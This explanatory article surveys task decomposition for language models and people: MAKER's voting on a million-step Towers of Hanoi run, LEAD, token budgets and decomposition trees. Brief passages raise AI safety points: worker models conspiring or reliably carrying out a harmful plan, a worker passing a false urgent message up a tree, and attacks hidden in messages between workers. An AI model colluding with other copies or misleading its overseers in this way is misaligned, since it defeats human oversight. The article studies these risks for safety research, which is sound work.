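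He therefore trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on examples of good divisions, generated with help from stronger models. When order doesn't matter, each worker splits its range in half between two copies, and the splitting continues until the ranges are short enough to read. When order matters, each worker reads one piece, updates a running record and hands the rest of the document to a new copy, as in Ought's chain. Workers also learned to keep reading, 200 tokens at a time, if the last item in their range was incomplete.

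The hardest part of dividing a task is often deciding what each worker should return. One training question was how many sections of a document have more sentences with a proper noun than without. A worker whose range ends halfway through a section can't tell which kind is more common in that section. It has to return both counts for each section, and the worker at the top must plan for this before assigning any work.

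The trained model's average score on RULER fell only from 0.949 at 10,000 tokens to 0.858 at 320,000, although its training documents had at most 14,000 tokens. It found hidden items perfectly at every length. But on questions about the most common words in a document, its score dropped from 1.00 to 0.18.

Sandlund explains that the model combined the counts in a way that loses information. Suppose each worker returns only the three most common words in its range. If those three differ from range to range, a word that ranks fourth in every range may be the most common in the whole document, but no worker will report it. The total will be wrong even if every worker answers correctly, because the replies leave out information that only the worker at the top could have known to request.

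Sandlund compares the trained model, limited to 8,000 tokens, with the original model reading the full text. On OOLONG-synth documents of 40,000 tokens, the original scored 0.388 and the trained model 0.535. He gives no scores for the original under the same limit, so it is hard to say how much of the performance comes from the training. He also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of providing examples, but the model drifted towards simpler strategies and did worse overall.

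### Tokens and minutes

Converting a limit of 8,000 tokens into minutes would allow a comparison with Ought's limit. Wu and colleagues' labellers read 600 tokens in 2.5 minutes, or 240 a minute. At that speed, a person would need about 33 minutes to read 8,000 tokens, and could read 3,600 in 15 minutes.

The conversion is different for writing. The labellers took about four minutes to write a summary of up to 128 tokens, which is roughly 30 tokens a minute, or fewer than 500 in 15 minutes. Claude Fable 5 writes about 65 tokens a second, according to Tirmazi and colleagues, so it would produce 58,500 in the same time. The model could therefore write more than 100 times as much as a person under the same 15-minute limit, and a person would need hours to use up a token limit that the model would reach in seconds.

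People think at no fixed rate and can do so without writing anything, so Mosaic's character limit did not restrict their thinking. A language model does its extended reasoning in tokens, which Inspect counts as output. A 100-token cap on all output therefore limits the model's thinking too. Capping only the final reply at 100 tokens does not limit thinking, and is closer to the rule that Ought came to prefer.

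A model's speed also depends on the hardware and on whether its copies work one after another or all at once, but neither changes how much work they do. A model may already know things that a person would have to spend most of the 15 minutes looking up, and token counts don't measure that knowledge.

Experiments that compare people with models can avoid the conversion by giving both the same text at each node and the same maximum reply length. Wu and colleagues came close, since their labellers and their model summarised the same passages under nearly the same length limits. The labellers' times then separately measure how much human work the tree saves.

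## One step per worker: a million-step task split to the limit

A worker limited to 8,000 tokens can still do many steps of a task in one call. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each worker exactly one step. Their system, MAKER, solved a puzzle that takes more than a million moves without a mistake.

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of discs of different sizes sits on the first of three pegs, and the player has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With D discs, the shortest solution has 2^D − 1 moves. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, and the 20 discs in this experiment take 1,048,575.

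Each call to the model contains the rules, the last move, the current position and a strategy. If the last move didn't involve disc 1, the smallest, the worker moves disc 1 to the next peg in a fixed direction. Otherwise, the worker makes the only legal move with another disc. With four discs, the second call would look like this:

```
The worker sees:
   previous move:  [1, 0, 1]
   current state:  [[4, 3, 2], [1], []]

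The worker returns:
   move = [2, 0, 2]
   next_state = [[4, 3], [1], [2]]
```

Each move specifies the disc, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. The state lists the discs on each peg from bottom to top. A program copies the returned state into the next call, so no worker receives the earlier moves or the number of moves left.

### Why one good worker isn't enough

Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. Its chance of solving the puzzle with 20 discs is:

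```
0.999^1,048,575 ≈ e^(−1,049)
```

This is less than one in 10^455. Starting again after each failure doesn't help. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that the number of attempts needed for this kind of task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Models that wrote out the whole solution in one answer did worse than this calculation suggests. They usually succeeded with up to five or six discs, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, they would have solved the puzzle with eight discs about three times in four. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes a similar collapse to small random errors that add up, not to a failure of reasoning. Earlier errors may also lead to later ones, since *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models make more mistakes when their context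 already contains some.

Giving each step to a fresh worker keeps earlier reasoning mistakes out of the context, but a million workers, each 99.9 per cent accurate, would still almost certainly fail the task. Splitting the task helps mainly because the system can check each step before taking the next one.

### A lead of three votes

MAKER checks a step by having workers do it independently until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, the first three answers settle the step if they are identical. If one of them differs, the leading answer needs two more votes to win four to one. Answers count as identical only if both the move and the new state match exactly.

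To calculate how well this works, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers are the same. If a worker is right with probability p, the vote picks the right answer with probability:

```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)
```

Let s be the number of steps in the task and m the number each worker does, so that there are s/m pieces to vote on. The chance of completing the whole task without an error is:

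```
(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)
```

The model that they eventually used, GPT-4.1-mini, got about 0.22 per cent of single steps wrong in tests. With one step per worker, the formula gives these results for the 20-disc puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | About e^(−2,309) |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 99.998% |

For a target probability t, the smallest sufficient lead is the following number, rounded up:

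```
ln(t^(−m/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)
```

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. At the same accuracy, a lead of four would be enough for a task of a billion steps.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a wrong answer is more common, requiring a larger lead makes that answer more likely to win. For example, if workers are right 40 per cent of the time and all make the same mistake the rest of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23 per cent of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to less than 2 per cent.

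### What longer pieces cost

If c is the cost of having a worker do one step once, the expected cost of the whole task is roughly:

```
c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))
```

With one step per worker, p^(m−1) equals 1, and at GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy the task costs about as much as three calls per step. With longer pieces, p^(m−1) shrinks, because two workers agree only if their whole sequences of moves match. A worker that makes several mistakes in a long sequence will probably give an answer that no other worker gives, which adds to the cost without bringing the vote closer to a decision.

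The next table applies the formula to GPT-4.1-mini, with k kept at three and the same accuracy at every step:

| Steps per worker | Cost compared with one step per worker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 times |
| 100 | 1.24 times |
| 1,000 | 9 times |
| 10,000 | 3.7 billion times |

The cost rises steeply once a piece is so long that a worker will probably make a mistake somewhere in it, which at this error rate means a few hundred steps. The formula is therefore a strong argument against pieces of 10,000 steps, but it gives little reason to prefer one step to ten. Ten-step pieces might even be cheaper, because a worker would read the instructions once for ten moves. The formula omits this saving, and also any loss of accuracy as a worker's own output fills the context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) includes both effects in its own model, where each step lengthens the context and each change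 of worker uses tokens on a summary.

### Throwing away long answers

MAKER also discards suspicious answers before they can count as votes. It rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted. A move must consist of exactly three whole numbers, and the new state must contain each disc from 1 to 20 exactly once. MAKER then asks another worker instead of trying to repair the bad answer.

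In the experiments described earlier, limits on output kept workers from doing too much of the task. MAKER also uses the limit to detect errors. GPT-4.1-mini used an average of 538 tokens per step. Its error rate was around 10 per cent for answers longer than about 700 tokens, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter answers.

One worker, for example, had to move a disc other than disc 1. It wrongly treated disc 2 as movable, although it was underneath disc 1, so it counted three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions. It went over the same options repeatedly, at one point raising the possibility that "the stacks are not as we think", until it reached the 2,048-token limit for that part of the experiment. A limit of 750 tokens would have stopped it much sooner.

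Long answers were so rare that removing them hardly changed average accuracy. It helped more on steps that confused several workers. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often with a generous token limit and a program that repaired bad formatting. The stricter rules removed some of these cases.

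Discarding answers also raises the expected cost, which is divided by the share v of answers that survive. Discarding one in ten therefore adds about 11 per cent.

The length limit works well here because every step requires about the same amount of thought. In a task with both easy and hard steps, a long answer might come from a worker dealing properly with a hard step. A single limit would then remove good answers to the hard steps, where they are most needed.

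### The run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of steps and estimated what each would cost for a 95 per cent chance of success. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* gives these figures, among others:

| Model | Wrong answers | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
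| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token of the proprietary models, but it made so many mistakes that it would have cost 12 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini. The reasoning model o3-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini, but not enough to justify its price. The open model gpt-oss-20B was the cheapest, but Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini because its provider was more reliable. None of the models could use tools.

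The first vote on each step used a temperature of 0, which makes the model give its most likely answer, and later votes used 0.1, which allows slight variation. Each step needed at least three votes, so the run required more than three million calls. The projected cost was about a third of a cent per move.

Every move was correct. The workers settled most steps with the first three votes, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially. A simpler rule of accepting the first answer to get three votes would also have given the right move every time.

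Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The third peg held 11 discs, which the prompt listed from 14 at the bottom to 2 at the top. Some workers read the list backwards, thought 14 was the top disc, and concluded that disc 13 could go on that peg. The right move was to take disc 2 off it. Some of these workers then wrote 13 at the beginning of the list and others at the end. Because the whole answer had to match, this split the votes for the wrong move between two candidates, which may have helped the right answer win.

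The tests beforehand could easily have missed such a step. In two runs on 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice. This suggests that steps the model regularly gets wrong are uncommon, but if a million steps include only a few, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none.

### A known plan, a short state and one right answer

The Turing-machine argument had already shown that tiny workers can carry out any procedure if they make no mistakes. MAKER adds a practical way to keep mistakes from accumulating and an estimate of what that costs. But the Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well.

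Meyerson and colleagues gave the workers a strategy, although they note that it is the one models most often suggest themselves. They did this to study how reliably models carry out instructions, separately from how well they come up with ideas. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the lab where most of the team works, describes MAKER as the "flawless execution of a known plan".

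A short program can solve the puzzle without any language model, but Meyerson and colleagues say they didn't need the solution. They wanted a task they could make as long as they liked, to see whether a system of models could keep working without errors. They also anticipate the objection that most real work tolerates a few mistakes. They answer that some safety-critical work does not, and that a task which allows none forces researchers to deal with even the rarest kinds of error. These are good reasons for using the puzzle to test reliability, but it doesn't test whether workers can divide an unfamiliar problem.

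The state of the puzzle is also very short, and it does not grow over a million moves. The next worker needs to know only how the twenty numbers are arranged on the three pegs and what the last move was. The programmers in Relay had no such summary to hand over.

Finally, every step has exactly one right answer, and a program can compare answers character by character. Ought's judges had no such answer to agree on when they rated a step. Good workers asked to summarise a paragraph or suggest a subquestion will give different answers, so MAKER's vote might never end. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model decide which answers mean the same thing, but that model would also make mistakes.

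They also expect small steps to make AI safer, because each one is easy to audit and independent workers would find it harder to conspire. But workers who check one another's moves would carry out a harmful plan as reliably as a good one.

### When the workers make the same mistake

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested one-step workers on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, using o4-mini as the model. A row contains n red checkers, an empty square and n blue checkers, and the two colours must swap places by sliding and jumping. Pushkin and Abbé again supplied the strategy and used MAKER's voting rule with a lead of three.

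| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One-step workers with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

The one-step workers failed on fewer than 200 moves because their errors clustered on a few hard steps, where o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move but left one checker out of a long row of the same colour when writing down the new position. Since many workers made the same mistake, the wrong answer won the vote.

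LEAD, the method Pushkin and Abbé propose, gives workers slightly larger pieces when they disagree. Several workers first do only the current step, and if all their answers match, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, workers write out eight moves at a time, some starting from the current position and others from the one before. The system discards sequences that contradict the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest on the current step. A worker may get a step right as part of a sequence even if it usually gets the same step wrong when it starts there.

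With 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about seven million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for simple voting. LEAD solved only three-quarters of the puzzles, but the result is good evidence that giving a worker only one step can be too little.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAKER, because Pushkin and Abbé left out its rule for discarding badly formed answers. They thought it unclear whether the rule would help with systematic errors. It probably would help with the most common one, a missing checker, because the answer then has the wrong length. MAKER rejected any position that didn't contain all 20 discs, and an equivalent check could count the checkers. But someone has to know what to check for, and many mistakes are less obvious.

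*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a good check is worth far more than additional votes. At step 10,241, for example, both wrong answers put a larger disc on a smaller one, so a program that tested for this would have rejected them. MAKER's program counted the discs but didn't check their order.

Voting can also fail in ordinary work when steps depend on one another. To work out the value-added tax on a sale, a system has to classify the product, then determine the jurisdiction, the rate and any exemption. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) points out that a wrong classification can distort every later step. If the workers who look up the rate are all given the same wrong classification, they may all agree on the wrong rate.

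Meyerson and colleagues accept that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task. They suggest rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models. Pushkin and Abbé's results support the second idea, because different models had trouble with mostly different steps.

### Finding the steps

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at a system that finds its own steps, with multiplication as the task. One group of workers proposes ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, each with a rule for combining the answers. Good splits rarely match word for word, so another group votes for the best proposal. The system repeats this for each part until the problem needs no further splitting or the system reaches a depth limit. Other workers then solve the smallest problems, and workers vote again to choose the best answers and combined results.

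With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, accuracy improved as the system required more votes. The system eventually solved all the test problems that multiplied two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those that multiplied two six-digit numbers. Nobody gave the workers a strategy, but people have taught and written about long multiplication for centuries, so the model's training data very likely included suitable methods. Meyerson and colleagues call the results promising and leave open whether some important problems can't be split this finely, or would need too much computation to find such a split.

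*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies a similar method to business tasks. A model divides a task into actions, each of which must be as small as possible, have a result that can be checked and allow only one right answer. Several workers then do each action and vote. The paper proves a lower bound on the chance that every action succeeds, assuming failures are independent. The bound covers only mistakes in carrying out the plan. If the model leaves out a necessary action, the workers can do every listed action correctly and still fail at the task.

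A system can also learn its plans from experience. *MetaDecomp* (2026) describes one that records how related tasks progress from one state to the next. It uses these records to write a list of instructions for a new task, and revises the list as the worker reports what happens. The records come from successful runs, so the system can learn to divide a kind of task only after completing some examples.

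## How the size of the budget changes what the decomposition must achieve

Workers could solve the Towers of Hanoi one move at a time, but in Checkers Jumping they did better when some of them wrote out eight moves at a time. It is hard to predict how large a piece each worker needs in puzzles like these. For reading tasks, we can calculate part of the budget's effect, because the limit on how much each worker can read determines how many workers a text needs and how many levels they form.

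### From a character limit to a tree

Suppose a group has to answer a question about a book of N characters, and nobody may read more than B characters. Every worker has to read a question, which takes up q characters. Workers at the bottom of the tree use the remaining B − q characters for a passage of the book. Workers higher up use them for the answers that come back. If each answer takes a characters, the number of subquestions a worker can usefully ask is at most:

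```
(B − q) / a, rounded down
```

In an illustrative case, a novel has 500,000 characters, each question has 100 and each answer has 50. With a limit of 400 characters per worker, each worker at the bottom can read the question and 300 characters of the novel, so the bottom level needs 1,667 workers. Each worker above them can combine six answers, so the next level has 278 workers, and the levels above that have 47, 8, 2 and 1. The tree has 2,003 workers and a depth of five.

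| Limit (B) | Branching | Workers at the bottom | Depth | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 5,000 | 13 | 10,005 |
| 400 | 6 | 1,667 | 5 | 2,003 |
| 800 | 14 | 715 | 3 | 772 |
| 1,200 | 22 | 455 | 2 | 477 |
| 5,100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 101 |

Halving the limit from 800 to 400 multiplies the number of workers by 2.6, and halving it again multiplies the number by five. This is because each worker takes in B − q characters of text or answers and passes on a characters, which shortens the material by B − q − a. The number of workers is therefore roughly:

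```
N / (B − q − a)
```

As the limit approaches 150 characters, the length of one question and one answer, workers read little except each other's messages. With a limit of 200 characters, they together read two million characters, four times the length of the novel. With a limit of 5,100, they read about 515,000, only slightly more than the novel's length.

The tree needs only one level below the top once B − q reaches the square root of a × N, which is 5,000 characters here. Most people can read that much in three or four minutes, so workers with 15 minutes each need only a very shallow tree to answer a simple question about a novel.

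### What the calculation leaves out

This is the smallest tree possible if everything goes right, and it ignores the limit on how much workers may write. Under the rule Ought came to prefer, a worker could take in 400 characters and send out 400, but six subquestions of 100 characters come to 600. If the worker keeps 50 characters for the reply, only three subquestions fit. The tree then grows to 2,503 workers and a depth of seven, unless the software lets a worker send the same wording to several people at once.

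Information also gets lost on the way up. A detail in the novel reaches the top worker only if an answer at every level includes it. If each answer has a 90 per cent chance of including it, the detail reaches the top worker 73 per cent of the time with a limit of 800 characters, 59 per cent with 400 and 25 per cent with 200.

More workers also make more mistakes. Suppose one wrong answer spoils the result and the group should be right nine times in ten. Each worker can then make a mistake at most once in about 19,000 tasks with a limit of 400, or once in about 7,300 with a limit of 800, although the larger tasks may be harder to do correctly.

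The calculation covers only one pass through the novel. If the top worker has a new question after seeing the first result, another 2,000 workers have to read the novel.

### The cheapest piece

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, analysed how the size of each piece affects the cost of using language models. They split an input of length n into pieces of length m, and every call also includes instructions of length L. The total amount that the models read is:

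```
(n/m) × (L + m) = n × (L/m + 1)
```

If a provider charges a fixed price per token, larger pieces are always cheaper, because the model reads the instructions fewer times. But in a standard language model, the computation for a long input can grow with the square of its length. The cost is then proportional to:

```
n × (L²/m + m + 2L)
```

This is lowest when m equals L, so with 1,000 tokens of instructions, the best piece size is also 1,000 tokens. A fixed overhead for each call makes the best size larger. These formulas count only the calls that read the input. In the novel example, the workers higher up also add to the total, and under the squared formula the best limit would be 300 characters, twice the combined length of a question and an answer.

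If speed matters more than money and p calls can run at once, it may be best to cut the input into p pieces. Chen and colleagues tested this by having models count the digits in strings of 200 letters and digits. The calculated waiting time for four simultaneous calls to a small model, Llama-3-8B, was shortest with pieces of 50 characters, as they had predicted. Smaller pieces gave more accurate counts but used more tokens.

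The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which makes counting harder for them. A program then added up the results, so combining them cost nothing and caused no errors. In a tree of human workers, though, a person has to combine the results. People usually charge by the hour, which is like a fixed price per token, so cost alone is no reason to give them small tasks.

### What the tree has to take over

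As the limit shrinks, the tree has to supply more of the context that a single reader picks up without noticing. Suppose the question about a detective novel is whether the doctor has an alibi. A worker who reads one chapter needs to know when the murder took place. A worker who reads 300 characters may see only "He left before nine and did not come back", and also needs to know who "he" is. Either the question has to include this context or somebody has to ask about the preceding passage.

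Instructions take up room too. If an alibi counts only when someone other than the doctor's wife saw him between nine and eleven, every worker who judges a passage has to know this. Answers also get longer when they have to explain which man they are about or how certain the worker is. Small limits leave much less room for such additions:

| | Limit of 400 | Limit of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions of 100 characters, answers of 50 | 2,003 workers, depth 5 | 772 workers, depth 3 |
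| Questions of 250, answers of 50 | 5,005 workers, depth 8 | 1,002 workers, depth 3 |
| Questions of 100, answers of 150 | 3,340 workers, depth 11 | 955 workers, depth 5 |

Lengthening the questions by 150 characters multiplies the number of workers by 2.5 under the smaller limit but by only 1.3 under the larger one. Lengthening the answers by 100 characters more than doubles the depth under the smaller limit. Workers under the smaller limit therefore have to find questions that need little explanation and have short answers, and they have less room to write them.

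A smaller budget also changes how strategy is chosen. Someone reading the whole story may suspect the doctor, then find a railway timetable and start considering the nephew. In the tree with a 400-character limit, the top worker must decide what to ask before seeing any of the text, and every change of plan requires another pass. An experimenter can avoid this by supplying a good plan, as Meyerson and colleagues did, but then the workers don't have to find one.

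A reader of the whole story also notices mistakes. If a witness places the doctor in London on the evening when an earlier chapter had him in Paris, the reader will probably remember the earlier chapter. A worker with a 400-character limit can compare two passages only if each is at most 150 characters long. The novel contains 3,334 passages of that length, which form more than five million pairs. With a limit of 5,100, the passages can be 2,500 characters long and there are only 19,900 pairs. Under the 400-character limit, the group can't compare every pair, so it must know where to look for contradictions.

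Workers who can read 5,000 characters will usually see a whole conversation at once, so an experiment with that limit reveals little about whether people could piece together the conversation's meaning from fragments. But if the answer is in a single sentence, even a very tight limit mainly tests whether the group can find that sentence.

### What one worker can do alone

Whether a limit is tight depends on what one worker can do within it, which an experimenter can measure. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) did this for reading while building a test for language models. The researchers hired writers to read stories and articles of up to 6,000 words and write multiple-choice questions about them. To find out which questions required more than skimming, they gave each one to five people with a 45-second limit.

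Participants first read the question and its four options without the text. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search for words in it, and five more seconds to choose an answer. Each round had ten questions, each about a different text, so participants couldn't learn a text by answering several questions about it in a row.

Pang and colleagues classified half of the questions as hard because most of the five people got them wrong in 45 seconds. They then gave a sample of questions to people with no time limit, three for each question, and took the majority answer. It was right for 89.1 per cent of the hard questions and 97.0 per cent of the others. Careful readers can therefore usually answer the hard questions, but most people can't in 45 seconds, which would make these questions a good test for a tree of 45-second workers.

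Such a test would still have to allow for guessing. The people with 45 seconds earned 20 cents for each correct answer and an average of $1.03 for each round of ten, so they got about half the questions right. Random guessing would get 25 per cent right. The best language model that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3 per cent.

An average can also hide a few workers who don't need help. If one programmer in 20 can solve a puzzle alone in ten minutes, a chain of 41 programmers has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one who can. According to a second-hand account from a Relay participant, chains usually ended when somebody, often the same person, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in one turn. If so, some of Relay's few successes are not evidence that the players could build on one another's work. Experimenters should record how many people succeed alone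 as well as how people do on average.

Another approach is to ask the same person for an answer at several points. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, did this with two kinds of question. In one, participants estimated which of two quantities was larger. They gave a probability after 15 seconds and could change it during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. In the other, they judged whether statements by politicians were true and could search the web, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

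For example, one question asks whether the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328 million. The coins weigh about 30 pounds and Canada covers nearly four million square miles, so the answer is yes. Fifteen seconds is barely enough time to estimate either number, but the question can be split into one about the weight and one about the area.

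Slow judgments were significantly more accurate than fast ones, but the difference was smaller than Evans and colleagues had expected. Many people began at 50 per cent and became more confident later. They didn't have to use all their time, so a "slow" judgment could take less than 30 seconds. The researchers wanted to train models to predict slow judgments from fast ones, and concluded that their data had serious limitations for this. If judgments made in four minutes are only slightly more accurate than those made in 15 seconds in a decomposition experiment, the time limit isn't reducing accuracy much, and a decomposition tree has little room to show an improvement.

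Hurried people also tend to make particular kinds of mistakes. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, had people solve combinatorial puzzles under various time limits. As the limits got tighter, people gradually fell back on patterns of choice they had learned earlier. Models of this kind usually make the probability of choosing an option x proportional to:

```
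P₀(x) × e^(βU(x))
```

Here P₀ is how often the person would choose x out of habit, U is how good x is, and β is larger when the person has more time or ability to think. Suppose that out of habit the person would choose a wrong option four times as often as the right one, and that the right option is better by one unit. The person then chooses correctly 20 per cent of the time if β is 0, 40 per cent if it is 1 and 83 per cent if it is 3. Voting won't correct such mistakes if everyone voting is in a hurry and has the same habit.

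For language models, an experimenter can plot the score against the number of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than such tests usually allow. On average, their scores rose by these amounts:

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points |
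|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied a great deal between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems, but the results still show how misleading it can be to compare systems with different token budgets. If a tree that spent five million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam scored 12 points higher than a single model limited to 64,000, the single model would probably have gained about as much from the larger budget. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped a single model, so a clear improvement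 from a tree would need an explanation other than its larger budget.

A fair comparison must also hold other conditions constant. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and gave credit if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra attempts added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct. A worker in a tree returns one answer and usually gets no such feedback, so the lone worker in the comparison should also have to choose one answer. Another control is to split the same number of tokens among several independent attempts. This helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the two tests made up of separate questions.

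Each new model also needs its own measurements, because a limit that forces one model to divide its work may leave its successor enough room to do the work undivided. Newer models solved harder tasks and generally got further with large budgets. On four of six tests, they also used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve.

### What a failed experiment shows

Some critics of factored cognition think that anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted the poor results of Relay and Mosaic. Companies have strong financial reasons to divide intellectual work well, yet they often do it badly. A business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together will usually produce a worse one than an owner who knows the law, because neither understands both what the business needs and what a contract can do. The critics accept that some work, such as production-line work, divides well. But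 to rely on decomposition for alignment, researchers would need it to work for nearly every problem, and one part that people can't divide may spoil the result.

People who have designed complex devices make a similar argument about time limits. A team of ten engineers can design something that none of them could design alone, but they constantly explain things to each other, until each understands much of what the others are doing. One of them may then notice that the best way to solve a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm. If a hundred people did the same work with a tenth of the time each, nobody would understand enough of the project to notice this.

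Another objection is that understanding works like a meeting in which anyone may interrupt. Someone who knows that Python programs run the same way on Windows and Mac also knows many exceptions, but thinks of them only when a file path or a system library comes up. Similarly, a person at a meeting may sit quietly until a colleague suggests something that she tried last week without success. In a tree, she would have answered her subquestion and left. Strong HCH lets others consult her again, but they would have to know that she had something to add.

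The budget determines whether every worker can review all the answers. With a limit of 5,100 characters, the 100 answers from the bottom of the illustrative tree total 5,000 characters, so every worker could come back, read them all and object to any that seemed wrong. With a limit of 400, the bottom answers total about 83,000 characters, and nobody can read more than six at once. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what information each worker needs.

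Some people who remained hopeful about decomposition hadn't expected Relay to go well either. Before anyone had played it, one of them predicted that solving the puzzle about cubes in ten-minute turns would take more than 50 times as long as solving it alone. That would be over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. They thought a 45-minute problem would be much more manageable, though perhaps only because the fifth player would ignore the notes and find the answer alone. The average Relay problem got about seven turns, so the results fit this forecast as well as they fit the critics' view.

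A failure that both sides expect does little to settle their disagreement. Suppose a critic gives an experiment a 99 per cent chance of failing and a defender gives it 90. A failure would shift the odds towards the critic by a factor of only 1.1, while a success would shift them towards the defender by a factor of ten. This would justify testing very hard tasks in the hope of a surprising success, but it also means that the defender can see many such experiments fail without changing their mind much.

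Defenders also argue that copies of a model could work together better than people do. The copies would share a goal, so they would have less reason to compete for credit. A method that works for one copy is available to all the others, whereas teaching a method to 2,000 people for an hour each takes 2,000 person-hours. Automating the routine steps would allow much larger trees than Ought could fill with volunteers. Ought also thought that its participants needed more practice.

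The critics doubt that these differences are large enough. In their experience, even companies of 20 people who all want the same thing have trouble coordinating, partly because people can't easily tell how much work a request will cause for someone else. Organisations also seem to get worse as they grow, so it would be surprising if an enormous one worked better. A large tree produces more misleading answers, and the most persuasive spread furthest. Someone far down might ignore the subquestion and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Well-meaning workers could pass this message all the way up even if it was false.

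The argument about shared methods seems the most promising for the defenders and is the easiest to test. A small group could spend months developing a method and then give it to newcomers. The newcomers' results would show how much of the earlier trouble came from lack of practice. The argument from size is much harder to test, because no human experiment will ever be large enough.

Varying the budget would also make failures more informative. Suppose a group fails with a limit of 400 characters, and the experimenter repeats the test with similar questions at 800 and 1,600, measuring lone workers at each limit. If the tree succeeds at 800 while lone workers still fail, the original limit was too tight for that group. If the tree succeeds only at limits where lone workers do as well, decomposition didn't help at any limit. Ought's published results don't include a series like this.

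### The smallest workable budget

If smaller budgets make decomposition harder, there may be a minimum below which it stops working, however many workers take part. One reason is that each worker needs enough room for the text it must read. With a limit of less than 200 characters, workers on the novel can't read a question and two answers, so they can't form a tree. They could still form a chain in which each worker reads the question, the previous worker's 50-character note and a little more of the novel. At 160 characters, each would read ten new characters, and the novel would need 50,000 workers in a row. At 150, there would be no room for new text. But this minimum depends on how the questions and answers are worded, and pointers can shorten them.

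Workers need only a tiny budget to carry out a known procedure, since workers who each read one symbol can run any program. Christiano asks whether very limited workers can also come up with the reasoning. He imagines an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions. The question is whether enough copies of this person could become arbitrarily smart or would get stuck at some level. We can call the smallest budget at which they don't get stuck the universality threshold.

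Christiano points out that if human reasoning has no upper limit of this kind, some sufficient set of questions must exist, because the set could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. This proves very little about how small the set could be. The threshold might be a few words or many pages.

For security, his scheme also needs the threshold to be low enough. If workers can reason well only with messages that are complicated enough to contain attacks, no limit is both safe and sufficient. A limit of 400 characters might then allow attacks and still be too short for workers to reason well.

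The threshold also depends on what the group has to understand. *Towards formalizing universality* raises the possibility that some kinds of reasoning work even though people fundamentally can't understand them. It defines ascription universality, which a question-answering system has if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. For example, if a program has learned to predict from vibrations which bridges will need repairs, a group that is better informed than the program would know whatever the program has learned. The same group might not be better informed than a large language model, and might then need more time or more text per worker.

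Christiano uses an artificial example to show how a time limit can create a sharp threshold. A person has memorised a random "yes" or "no" for every string of ones and zeros, but can recall the answer only after hearing the string at one digit a second. If nobody may work for more than 60 seconds, no number of copies of this person can find the answer for a string of 61 digits. The answers for shorter strings don't help, because they are random too. Real knowledge rarely has such a sharp threshold. A translator who can hear only half a sentence will still understand part of it, so a tighter limit is more likely to make the translation worse than impossible.

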